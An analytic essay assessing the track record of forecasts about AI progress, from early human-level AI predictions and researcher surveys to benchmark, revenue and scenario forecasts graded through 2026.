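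Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, examined the replies before grading any of them. On the programming question, no possible result fell within more than half of the respondents' 90% ranges, so at least half of them had to be wrong. If the ranges had been well calibrated, about nine in ten would have been right on average. Anyone unsure could have answered "0 to 100%" and been certain to be right. Carlini found the same overconfidence across all the questions, both among people who expected AGI soon and among people who thought AI was a fad.

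The interval score adds a range's width to a penalty for missing the true value, so lower scores are better. For a 90% range, each point of a miss adds as much to the score as 20 points of width. If the AI beats everyone, the true value is 100%, and a forecaster who answered 90–97% scores 7 + 20 × 3 = 67, while one who gave the much vaguer 50–100% scores 50.

Carlini's respondents were volunteers who had nothing to gain from a good answer, and the survey had other faults, such as a question that did not accept answers above $3 trillion, which probably cut off the top of some people's ranges. But forecasters who compete for points have made the same mistake. *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* looked at 16 questions with numerical answers and found that only two of the results fell within the middle half of the community's forecast, where about eight should have been. Both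 were counts of papers published on a topic, which are easy to extrapolate. If the 16 questions were independent, a calibrated community would do this badly only about once in 500 tries, but they probably were not, so the true odds are less extreme.

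## How older predictions and researcher surveys turned out

People have been predicting human-level AI since 1950, so some of their dates have already passed. Because few of these predictions came with probabilities, graders have had to use cruder methods than the scoring rules in the previous section.

### Always twenty years away

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a collection of 257 AI predictions that two researchers had gathered for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Of these, 95 gave a date for machines with roughly human mental abilities. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, so that "between 2030 and 2050" became 2040.

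The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years were common. The most common range was 16 to 25 years ahead, with 21 of the 62 predictions labelled "expert" and 13 of the 33 labelled "non-expert". The 15 predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts had nothing to add on this question. The failed predictions were bound to be fairly short-range, though, since a prediction made in 1990 for 2050 could not have failed by 2012.

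The comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the public dataset has no column for expertise but does have one for predictions based on "expert authority", with exactly 62 entries. An AI researcher who gave an argument could therefore count as a non-expert, while one who just stated an opinion counted as an expert. Five people, including the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that the finding was an error.

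Armstrong then recounted the predictions by the forecasters' actual fields.

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small, but they clearly differ. The difference doesn't show that the AGI researchers are right, since people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it.

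AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* removes duplicates, survey results and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years from the original collection, which leaves 65 predictions. Several of the original findings still hold. The predictions disagree by many decades, and Armstrong's recount shows a preference for dates 10 to 25 years away, though this preference is much weaker among AI researchers who don't work on AGI. Contrary to a popular theory, people also don't tend to predict that AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. Only 12 of the 55 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala could check were within five years of the forecaster's expected death, and AI Impacts found almost no correlation between forecasters' ages and how far away they predicted AI to be.

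Predictions made before and after 2000 put AI about the same number of years away. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* treats this as weak evidence that forecasters were not responding to new information. The evidence is weak because a forecaster like Ana in the first section, who gives every year the same 3.4% chance, would always put the median 20 years away and still be consistent. But at that rate, the chance of no human-level AI between 1950 and 2012 was only about 12%, so anyone who had kept saying "twenty years" should have become less confident in that forecast.

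All six predictions in the dataset from before 1980 put human-level AI less than 30 years away, which fits the early pioneers' reputation for wild optimism. But these predictions came from people who chose to make a public statement. Most of the computer scientists in Donald Michie's survey in the early 1970s thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014. AI Impacts found that in later decades, too, surveys gave dates roughly ten years later than public statements by similar people.

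### The milestones of 2016

The 2016 AI Impacts survey also asked about 32 narrower tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared the year by which the median respondent gave AI a 50% chance of managing each task with the year in which three judges thought it first did. By 2023, six tasks had come earlier than expected and six were late. Three others, such as sorting very long lists, came up to a year late, but Alexander seems to have counted them as on time.

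Only one result fell outside what Alexander calls the respondents' 90% range. They had been 90% sure that AI would beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by 2022, and it had not. However, hardly any of the forecasts could yet have failed in this way. Of the 32 tasks, only three, including Angry Birds, had a 90% date that had passed by early 2023 (dates from Levermore 2023).

Levermore used a fairer test, comparing the number of tasks respondents expected AI to be able to do by February 2023 with the number it could do. Their probabilities add up to about nine, and Levermore counted ten successes. He also calculated a Brier score and checked how it would have changed if every date had been earlier or later.

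| Forecasts | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| As given in 2016 | 0.21 |
| Every wait 1.2 times as long | 0.25 |
| Every wait 1.5 times as long | 0.27 |
| Every wait divided by 1.2 | 0.24 |
| Every wait divided by 1.5 | 0.29 |
| Dates shuffled at random among the tasks | 0.31 |

The respondents judged the overall pace well. They also had some idea of which tasks AI would achieve first, though less than the last row suggests. That row comes from a single shuffle, and the average over all shuffles would be about 0.27. Giving every task a 31% chance, the share of tasks that AI had achieved, would have matched the respondents' score of 0.21. Nobody could have known that share in 2016, but the comparison suggests that the respondents were better at judging the pace of the whole field than at judging particular tasks.

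Both graders counted what AI had publicly done, whereas the survey asked what a leading lab could do within a year if it tried. Labs may have been able to do the Angry Birds task but not thought it worth the expense. A more serious reason for doubt is that the respondents' median wait was exactly ten years for 15 of the 32 tasks, which is suspiciously round.

### Dating things that had already happened

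AI Impacts asked about the same tasks again in summer 2022, and the answers made Alexander doubt that the first group had been skilful. He counts nine milestones that AI reached earlier than the 2022 respondents expected and none that it reached late. That tally alone means little, because the earliest date they gave for any task was 2024, and nothing could be late by 2023. The individual answers reflect much worse on the respondents. A program called Pluribus had beaten top professionals at poker in 2019, but they expected AI to be able to win the World Series of Poker in 2027. They expected AI to write simple Python code in 2025, four years after the judges thought it had done so.

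Some respondents may have assumed that a survey would not ask about finished tasks, and so looked for a harder reading of the question. ChatGPT provides a test without this problem because it came out a few months after the survey. According to the judges, it met five more of the milestones, which respondents had expected to take between four and ten years. Across all the tasks, the correlation between the expected order and the actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2.

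Alexander's explanation is that people choose a number of years that sounds right for the difficulty of a task, whatever year it is. The writer Charles Platt had similarly joked that AI itself was always 30 years away. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical predicted date moved by three years. It would not have moved if respondents had kept to their original dates, and it would have moved by six years if they had always given the same number of years. Someone who says "ten years" about every moderately hard task will look farsighted if progress happens to take about that long, but foolish if they are still saying "ten years" six years later.

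The problem persisted in 2023. Grace and colleagues report that respondents gave later dates than in 2016 for 15 of the 18 tasks that could be compared. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that the date for writing simple Python code was still 2025, although AI could arguably do it when the survey went out.

Two mathematical tasks were exceptions. According to Alexander, between 2016 and 2022 the median date for AI to prove theorems fit for a top journal moved from 2066 to 2037, and the date for matching the best competitors in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest, moved from 2051 to 2027. Armstrong and Sotala had warned that such dates are hard to predict because mathematical problems can need new insights, which are much less predictable than the results of steady work.

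The ten-year forecasts made in 2016 for 15 AI tasks reached their deadline in 2026. AI had done six of the tasks by early 2023. If the forecasts were well calibrated, seven or eight would be done by the deadline. Two more successes would make the forecasts about right, and many more would mean the respondents were too cautious.

### Thirteen years in fourteen months

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved from 2060 to 2047. The change is too large to be sampling noise. Critics of the researchers see it as proof that the 2060 forecast was careless.

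A forecaster's current probability should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Anyone who expects to forecast an earlier date next year should therefore move their forecast earlier now. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023 − 2026* applies this reasoning to individual forecasters, who have a reason to revise now if their past revisions suggest the direction of the next one.

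The rule allows large revisions, even after a single surprise, as long as they aren't predictable. Suppose a researcher in 2022 considers two possible worlds. HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving within 15 years in the fast world and within 50 years in the slow one, with a constant yearly chance in both. If the researcher gives the fast world a 22% probability, their median arrival date is 2060. Suppose also that something as capable as ChatGPT or GPT-4 had a 90% chance of appearing by late 2023 in the fast world and a 20% chance in the slow one. When it appears, the researcher should raise the probability of the fast world to about 55%, which moves the median to 2047.

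If nothing impressive had appeared, the same researcher would have had to move the median back to about 2071. The revision is reasonable only if the forecaster was ready to move in either direction, and we can't tell from a single pair of surveys whether the respondents were. Most respondents also answered only one of the two surveys, so few individuals could have revised their forecasts between them.

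The important question is whether the researchers could have known better in the summer of 2022. That April, Google had described PaLM, a language model that improved with size much as earlier research had predicted. Around that time, Metaculus forecasters moved their predicted date for a fairly easy version of AGI sharply earlier. Alexander quotes two forecasters who disagreed about whether that change was justified. One argued that even a predictable result removes uncertainty when it arrives. The other thought the community had been "wildly out of line with progress in the field" until then. The researchers answered their survey after PaLM came out and still gave almost the same HLMI date as in 2016.

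Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, suggested that people often revise their forecasts after a famous release because it makes them think about the question, rather than because of what it revealed. This explanation fits the researchers well. ChatGPT could have had this effect on people who had given the question little thought.

The revision by itself is therefore weak evidence of carelessness. The dates for poker and Python are stronger evidence, because they show that many respondents did not know what AI could already do. Neither justifies subtracting another 13 years from the 2047 date, since forecasts can also move later. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026.

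### Two verdicts on the futurists

Researcher surveys have a short history, so people who want evidence about longer forecasts turn to futurists. For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), Karnofsky wanted a group that had not become famous for being right, so he chose the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He commissioned Arb Research to find predictions in their non-fiction, mostly for 30 or more years ahead, and Arb graded each one as right, wrong or ambiguous. Karnofsky's percentages leave out the ambiguous cases, which include near misses.

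| | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous | Hit rate without ambiguous cases | Hit rate if they count as misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky was impressed by Asimov, who in 1964 foresaw phone screens for reading documents, but not by Heinlein, who got only one of 17 difficult predictions right. Overall, he judged that the three did about as well as one would expect of thoughtful people making a modest effort. Modern forecasts of transformative AI involve far more work, so he thinks they should be taken more seriously.

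The programmer Dan Luu reached the opposite conclusion in the same year. Luu took names from Wikipedia's list of futurists and graded their predictions exactly as written. None of the futurists with enough clear predictions to grade got more than 10% right. Kurzweil got 4 out of 59 right, or 7%, on a list that one of his business partners had cited as 86% correct. The 86% included 12 predictions that were a year or two off.

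The two also disagree about how to read an earlier grading of Kurzweil's predictions. Stuart Armstrong had recruited 34 volunteers to grade 105 predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2019, on a five-step scale from "true" to "false". Karnofsky added up all the votes, compared "true or weakly true" with "false or weakly false", and called Kurzweil's overall record between "mediocre" and "fine". Luu objected that adding up votes does not show how many predictions were correct. If 12% of the votes on each prediction were for "true", then 12% of all votes would be for "true", but no prediction would have a majority for "true". *Dan Luu on futurist predictions*, a reply to Luu, counted the same grades again in several ways.

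| Rule for calling a prediction true | Share of the 105 |
|---|---|
| Most common grade is "true" | 13% |
| Average grade is better than "weakly true" | 8% |
| Median grade is "true" | 6% |
| Average grade is closer to "true" than to "weakly true" | 3% |

The same votes can produce a hit rate more than four times as high, partly because of vague wording. For a prediction that cochlear implants would be very effective and widely used, the most common grade was "true", but many volunteers chose "false" or "weakly false", presumably because they had different ideas of "widely".

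Graders must also decide what counts as one prediction. If a paragraph makes three independent claims, each with a 70% chance of being right, a grader who scores them separately should expect a 70% hit rate, while one who requires the whole paragraph to be right should expect 34%. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil*, which reports an earlier grading of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, suspected that Kurzweil and his graders had divided the text differently. They may also have disagreed about whether "people use X" means most people or a few.

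Luu's strictness about dates is appropriate here, because a prediction that comes true ten years late doesn't help anyone planning for the next five. But Luu also refused to grade predictions that something "may" happen, which probably lowers the scores because the boldest claims remain. However, Kurzweil's few correct predictions were mostly safe ones, such as that the economy would not collapse, so even 7% may overstate the accuracy of his method of extending exponential trends. Luu found better records among people who knew their own industry deeply, such as Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s, but chose these examples from memory, knowing that they had done well.

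Strict and lenient graders can agree that futurists were overconfident. Karnofsky cites a study that found about 45% of the forecasts in *The Year 2000*, a well-known book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, to be accurate. His colleague Luke Muehlhauser read the book as claiming 90–95% confidence. Karnofsky considers 45% respectable for interesting predictions, and perhaps it is, but a reader who relied on the stated confidence would have expected only 5–10% of the forecasts to fail, and more than half did.

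## How recent forecasts of AI progress turned out

Forecasts made since 2021 are easier to grade than the futurists' predictions, because most came with probabilities and many concern test scores that anyone can look up. Forecasters have mostly underestimated what AI can do, and have sometimes overestimated how strongly society would respond.

### The jump on MATH

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best AI scores on four benchmark tests as of 30 June in each of the next four years. The tests included MATH, a set of mathematics contest problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. The forecasters used Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accuracy. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) compares their predictions for June 2022 with the results.

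| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Recognising images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The MATH and MMLU results were far out in the tails of the forecasts. The forecasters had not expected MATH scores to pass 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt had found even that surprisingly optimistic.

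Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty people could express, but this explains little of the forecasters' error on MATH. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought the result would very probably have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score. By June 2022, the actual score had already reached about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

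The timing makes the error look larger than it was. A system called Minerva set the MATH record on the day of the deadline, and the previous best score was about 7%. If the deadline had been one day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. The forecasters' real mistake was to give a large jump almost no chance. A reader of Steinhardt's post pointed out that the best score on LAMBADA, an earlier language test, had already risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

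Steinhardt then registered a personal forecast for June 2023. According to *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), the MATH result of 69.6% was at the 41st percentile of this forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, so neither was a surprise. Metaculus forecasters did slightly better. The Hypermind forecasters missed badly on MMLU again, although Steinhardt had pointed out publicly that a combination of two existing systems would probably already beat their median. One participant declined to forecast MMLU because they already knew GPT-4's score, many months before the public did.

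### The AI questions in the 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) asked forecasters to predict MATH and MMLU scores for 2024. In their first answers, from about July 2022, superforecasters gave a 5% chance that the best MATH score would exceed 55%. Steinhardt attributes this to their failure to predict Minerva's score of 50%, which came out close to the deadline for those answers. The superforecasters raised their forecasts before the tournament ended, but they were still too low.

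*What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes. Besides MATH and MMLU, it covers QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts, and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
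| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65. If the results were independent, someone who began by thinking the two groups' views of AI equally likely to be right should now favour the experts' view by 65 to 1. Under the same assumption, the experts gave the full set of results a 1 in 500 chance, and the superforecasters gave it a 1 in 32,000 chance.

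But the results were not independent, since all four depended on how quickly language models improved. At the opposite extreme, every future with an olympiad gold would also include the three high scores. The chance of all four results would then equal the chance of the gold, which the experts put at 8.6% and the superforecasters at 2.3%, so the ratio would fall to 3.7. The right ratio is probably much closer to 3.7 than to 65.

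Even a ratio of 65 would mean only that the experts were less wrong. A forecaster who had given each of the four results a 60% chance would beat the experts by 65 to 1 under the same calculation.

The experts' advantage on AI also disappears when questions on other subjects are included. Across the 38 questions with known answers, the gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts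 had also expected faster progress in AI than the superforecasters did, which made their AI forecasts more accurate.

Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which is like moving from the middle of the field to the top sixth. The medians may have beaten a forecast of no change, which individual participants had failed to do, but they did not beat trend extrapolation, even though the 169 participants had debated for four months.

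### Forecasts for 2025

At the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast the state of AI at the end of the year. The 421 people who answered were unusually bullish, and half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Most had worked on or studied AI, but usually for five years or less. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation.

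| Question | At the start | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research tasks (1 = human experts' baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: tasks from hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: extremely hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
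| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name advancing technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

On all five benchmarks, the median forecast was closer to the result than a forecast of no change would have been, though only narrowly on SWE-bench Verified. This was better than the tournament's individual participants did, but it was partly luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the FrontierMath record rose from 2% to 24%. The median FrontierMath forecast was around 30% too low before the announcement and around 10% too high afterwards, and these errors cancelled out to give a near-perfect overall median of 40%.

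The misses had different causes. On Cybench, some respondents did not extrapolate the existing trend, and many thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents reasoned that scores usually reach a test's ceiling soon after they start to climb steeply, but progress stalled at about 80%. Epoch AI found no convincing explanation for the stall, since various models have together solved 87% of the problems.

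Respondents could also give ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. On the benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it, a far better result than in Carlini's survey. But only about a third of respondents gave usable ranges, and they may have been the more careful ones. On revenue, only 58% of the ranges contained the answer.

The median revenue forecast was too low for two reasons. First, the survey gave a starting point of $4.7 billion, which was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times, which would have produced about $22 billion from the correct starting point, so the outdated figure explains a little under half of the error. Second, forecasters underestimated growth. Revenue grew 4.8 times in a year, while many respondents had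 written that they were extrapolating growth of two or three times.

A forecast of no change in public concern about AI, by contrast, would have been much more accurate than the median forecast. Some respondents expected job losses and safety worries to move AI up the list of national problems, but this had hardly begun by the end of 2025.

Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity and 65% for the models' ability to act autonomously, and both ratings rose. The rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons also rose, though respondents had given that only a 30% chance. Many had argued that models would not invent truly new threats, and they seem to have been right. But the higher rating also applied if a model gave meaningful help to people with only basic training, and respondents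 underestimated how soon that would happen.

AI Digest repeated the exercise for 2026. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists questions on benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up AI research. The survey closed on 25 January 2026. It has no final scores yet because its questions run to the end of the year.

### Overtaken within weeks

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP)'s questions are mostly about 2030 and later, but AI has already reached some of the levels the panel forecast. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% within a few weeks of the survey closing, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

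This is less dramatic than it sounds, because the test had only 15 problems and GPT-5.2 solved five. A reader of the institute's post noted that the four best earlier models had each solved just one problem, but together had solved three different ones. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would get at least five out of 15 right about one time in twenty. Luck may therefore explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

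A stronger example is the panel's spring 2026 forecast of METR's time horizon, the length of the longest software tasks that AI completes with 80% reliability. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected it to be 3.4 hours at the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that on 8 May, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's forecast and within half an hour of the other two, with more than seven months left in the year.

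The panel had in effect forecast a slowdown. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months means that the horizon doubles about every seven months. Earlier that April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had described a faster trend, which Kokotajlo estimated as a doubling every 4 months and Lifland as one every 4.5. At those rates, a horizon of 1.5 hours would grow to between 5.5 and 6.4 hours by the end of the year. As in the 2022 tournament, forecasters could have extrapolated the trend, but most predicted slower progress.

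### The Millennium Prize question

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one of them. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked when AI would solve, or substantially help solve, another. In August and September 2025, the median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more, and another quarter put it at 10% or less.

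Within about a year, AI had solved one Millennium Prize problem, and it helped to solve another soon afterwards. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (Daily Baltic, 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 150-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, found with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines long in Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematical arguments. Independent mathematicians verified it the next day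 with several proof checkers.

The people who gave the lowest numbers for LEAP's 2027 question will nevertheless probably score best. The question depends on the Clay Institute accepting a solution, and its rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. No solution from 2026 can qualify before late 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* reports that Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works on LEAP, gave 2% for 2027 because of the two-year wait, but 40% for 2030. His 2% will get a better Brier score than the median expert's 10% because he accounted for the rules, so the difference will not measure how well anyone judged AI's mathematical ability.

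The 2030 question is a better test, although the rules could still affect the result. The Clay Institute took seven years to recognise the one earlier solution, and Alpöge did not publish a conventional paper. Some panellists who answered 20% probably allowed for such delays.

In their written explanations, many forecasters who gave low probabilities wrongly argued that language models could only recombine known techniques and that a Millennium problem would need an entirely new kind of AI. Others relied on the base rate of one solution in 25 years, which did not account for a new kind of problem-solver. Those who gave high probabilities pointed to AI's rapid progress on mathematics tests and to a public statement by Google DeepMind's chief executive.

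Metaculus forecasters did not anticipate the Riemann proof either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that just before the announcement they forecast a proof around 2035, compared with the 2040s in July. Mowshowitz adds that many of them seldom update their forecasts, so an up-to-date forecast would have been somewhat earlier, but still nowhere near 2026.

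On one prediction market, the implied probability that P versus NP, another Millennium problem, would be resolved before 2028 then rose from 5% to more than 50% in about a week. Mowshowitz considers this an overreaction, though he thinks 5% was too low.

### Two scenarios

Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, written in 2021, forecast how AI would develop each year up to 2026. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander wrote that someone who did not check the date might take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the four years since. This is an impression rather than a count of hits and misses, and Alexander helped write Kokotajlo's next scenario. Kokotajlo has acknowledged one miss, that AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared.

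The 2021 scenario is well known largely because it held up, so AI 2027 is a fairer test. AI 2027, published by Kokotajlo, Lifland and others in April 2025, follows a fictional company from 2025 until AI takes over AI research in 2027.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) grades the early part of the group's own forecast. It estimates a pace for each measurable prediction, where 100% means on schedule and 50% means that progress was half as fast as predicted. It puts the overall pace at about 65%. The simple average of the 15 predictions was 75%, but seven of them concerned computing power, so the overall figure weights each subject equally.

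Some of the details show how much depends on the grader:

- The authors had predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72%. They counted 74.5% as the best actual score and called progress surprisingly slow.
- METR's time horizon grew at 104% of the pace in their forecasting model, but at only 66% of the pace in the graph they had published, which contained an error. A strict grader would use the graph, since that is what readers saw.
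- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion they had predicted. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted.
- They had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but now estimate a lead of no more than two months.

An outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027*, was more favorable. It gives the SWE-bench Verified score as 80% in August 2025 and 82% at the end of September, and calls the prediction remarkably close. The two assessments used different scores for the same model, Claude Opus 4.1, and the higher one probably comes from letting the model make several attempts and choose the best. Epoch AI probably did not count such results either, since its figure for the end of the year was 80.9%. The predicted gain was only 13 points, from 72% to 85%, so the choice of score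 determines whether the prediction was mostly right or mostly wrong.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) regraded AI 2027 in August 2026 and raised the estimated pace of progress to between 70% and 90% of what the scenario predicted. The new grade is not fully comparable with the old one because it leaves out older predictions, including the incorrect one about a benchmark score in mid-2025. The largest error was again about public concern over AI, which did not increase in the survey chosen to measure it. The update also acknowledges that China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort by mid-2026, and that leading companies were less secure against hackers and disloyal staff than predicted.

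Three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concluded that reality was ahead of the AI 2027 scenario on the scenario's most important measure, how much AI speeds up AI research. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred from this that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario. In August, even their most aggressive model forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%.

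If METR's estimate is right, forecasters who expect faster progress than almost anyone else were also surprised. However, the estimate is a judgement about one company, and METR would not be surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. If the speed-up was close to 1.3 times, the August forecast was much less wrong. The forecasters' grade also went from 65% to "ahead of schedule" in nine months, partly because they changed what they were measuring.

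### Too slow on mathematics, too fast on people

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in AI Digest's 2025 survey, made predictions for 2026 in five areas, which allows the areas to be compared. For each area, Cotra named one task that AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports how these predictions stood on 13 August.

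| Area | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest olympiad problem: done | Write a paper fit for a top journal: arguable |
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at a card game: not done |
| Making games | Simple story game: probably done | Game as good as an acclaimed one: not done |
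| Video | Coherent four-minute film: close | Film of festival standard: not done |
| Organising | Children's party: unclear | Wedding for 100 guests: not done |

Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than expected, but the table only weakly supports this. If the probabilities were right, AI should manage five of the ten tasks by the end of December, or about three by mid-August at a steady rate. By mid-August it had managed between two and four. The table shows more clearly that progress differed by area, with mathematics well ahead of Cotra's expectations and video and organising roughly on schedule.

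Most of the other forecasts show the same difference. Forecasters underestimated progress most in mathematics, programming and hacking, where a computer can check an answer immediately and developers can train a model on millions of attempts. They did better, or expected too much, where success depends on dealing with other people or on institutions changing course. Planning the wedding in Cotra's forecast would take months of negotiation with caterers and photographers, with no automatic way to check whether the AI was doing well.

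Revenue is an exception to this pattern. It depends on millions of customers deciding that AI is worth paying for, and AI Digest's respondents underestimated it more than any other measure. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who holds that models become impressive as fast as the optimists predict but useful only as fast as the sceptics predict, and notes that the revenue figures are evidence against the second claim. The revenue is still small next to the change that defines transformative AI. The $30.4 billion that surprised the forecasters is about a thousandth of annual US economic output.

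## What people inside AI companies predict, and how they have fared

Most outside forecasters underestimated AI, while people inside AI companies expected faster progress, and some expected too much. Their views become public in three ways. Chief executives make statements, usually without giving a probability and to an audience that includes customers and investors. Company surveys of staff show how widely employees share their leaders' optimism. Companies also announce targets, which are plans as much as forecasts, since a company can meet one by spending more money or interpreting it generously when the date arrives.

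### What Anthropic's staff expect

In August 2026 Anthropic surveyed its own employees and had a polling firm ask the public most of the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares the answers of 1,334 staff and 10,980 US adults.

| | Anthropic staff | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
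| Expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by 2030 | Over half | 5% of workers |
| Average share of their own work they expect AI to be able to do by 2030 | 75% | 28% (workers) |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI today | 59% | 26% of those who use AI at work |

According to Park's (2026) Korean summary of the full study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, respondents saw eight tasks, from everyday emails to a Nobel-level discovery, and said when AI could do each as well as an experienced professional, whether or not anyone would use it for that. Staff and the public gave similar answers for today but very different ones for 2030, so they disagree mostly about how fast AI will improve.

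The 91% is a share of people, not a probability, so it counts an employee who was 60% sure the same as one who was certain. The 39% excludes members of the public who answered "don't know", who made up between 12% and 21% of public respondents, depending on the question. Counting them as not expecting the discovery would lower the figure to between 31% and 34%. Staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option.

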